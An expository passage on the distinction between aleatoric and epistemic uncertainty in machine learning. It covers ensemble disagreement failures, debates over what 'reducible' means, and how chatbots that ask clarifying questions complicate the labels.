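This is consistent with the earlier proof that more tests never raise the valve's expected epistemic term, because the two calculations count different things as epistemic. For the valve, the epistemic term included everything the analyst didn't know about p. In Young's example it includes only uncertainty about which of the two candidates to choose, and uncertainty about the curve itself falls into the other term. That other term shrinks by at least as much as the epistemic term grows, because new data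 can't raise the total entropy on average.

In a simpler case, two fair coins are tossed out of sight, and the task is to predict the second. Knowing the first would not help, so the mutual information between them is zero. A sensor then reports only whether the coins match. The second coin is still uncertain by one bit, but knowing the first would now reveal it, so the entire bit has changed from aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty.

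Young's results on ensembles may matter more in practice. Eight small neural networks learned to forecast a noisy version of machine B. As training went on, every network arrived at a forecast of 50%, the best available from the training data. Because the networks then agreed, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from about 63% of the true value to about 0.1%, while the true value stayed the same. Someone who used disagreement between the networks to measure ignorance would have concluded that there was nothing left to learn about B.

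### Is reducible by some data enough?

Few researchers would defend the definition if it were taken literally. Most would say that some data could, in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty, and pressing B's button once would provide such data.

Young accepts that this removes the contradiction but says it gives up the original definition, since "reducible" now depends on which data a person is willing to collect. Young also argues that people still build and test systems as if the literal version were true, assuming that more data of the same kind will reduce epistemic uncertainty. Active-learning systems request more samples of the usual kind when epistemic uncertainty is high. Researchers check a new estimator by showing that its epistemic figure shrinks as the data set grows, and at least one widely used estimator has that shrinkage written into its formula.

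The reply also makes aleatoric uncertainty hard to estimate. If epistemic uncertainty is whatever some data would reduce, aleatoric uncertainty is whatever no data would reduce. As with the delivery notes in the concrete stockpile, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can then be too high because nobody has thought of a measurement that would reduce it.

A researcher can avoid the problem by specifying which new data they mean. For example, an experiment can test the claim "Further photographs from this camera won't reduce this error." Bickford Smith and colleagues call for the same specificity by including the data-collection policy in the definition, and *JUCAL* does so by raising the question of what counts as an example.

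### Systems that can ask a question

A chatbot can get more information about a case during a task. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The answer depends on the country, which the user hasn't specified. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a set of real Google queries are ambiguous in ways like this.

Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either of two countries with different release dates. A chatbot that has learned every release date in the world will still give each date a 50% probability, and so will any other well-trained model. Because the models agree, the entropy formula classifies the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. More training won't remove it, but asking the user which country they mean would. Machine B's uncertainty was epistemic by the same formula, even though more training data could not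 reduce it.

One could argue that the aleatoric uncertainty never fell, because the original question still has one bit and the question with the country added is a different input with none. This argument works well for a table, where adding a column changes the form of every input. Kirchhof and colleagues think it works less well for a chatbot, whose input is text both before and after the user replies. For the chatbot, the uncertainty was reducible all along because it could ask the user. Once it stops asking, the remaining uncertainty is irreducible unless it later asks another question.

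The label then depends on when the chatbot decides to stop asking questions. Too many questions will drive the user away, but if it asks too few, it must either give a long answer that covers every case or assume a country without saying so. It may also ask out of habit for something the user has already said. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that chatbots could learn good habits for routine exchanges, such as customer service, from records of past conversations. They also accept that the aleatoric and epistemic labels remain useful when researchers choose training examples. But the chatbot still has to judge whether a particular user can supply the missing information. Someone settling a pub bet may not know which country's date the bet was about, and then the best the chatbot can do is give both dates.
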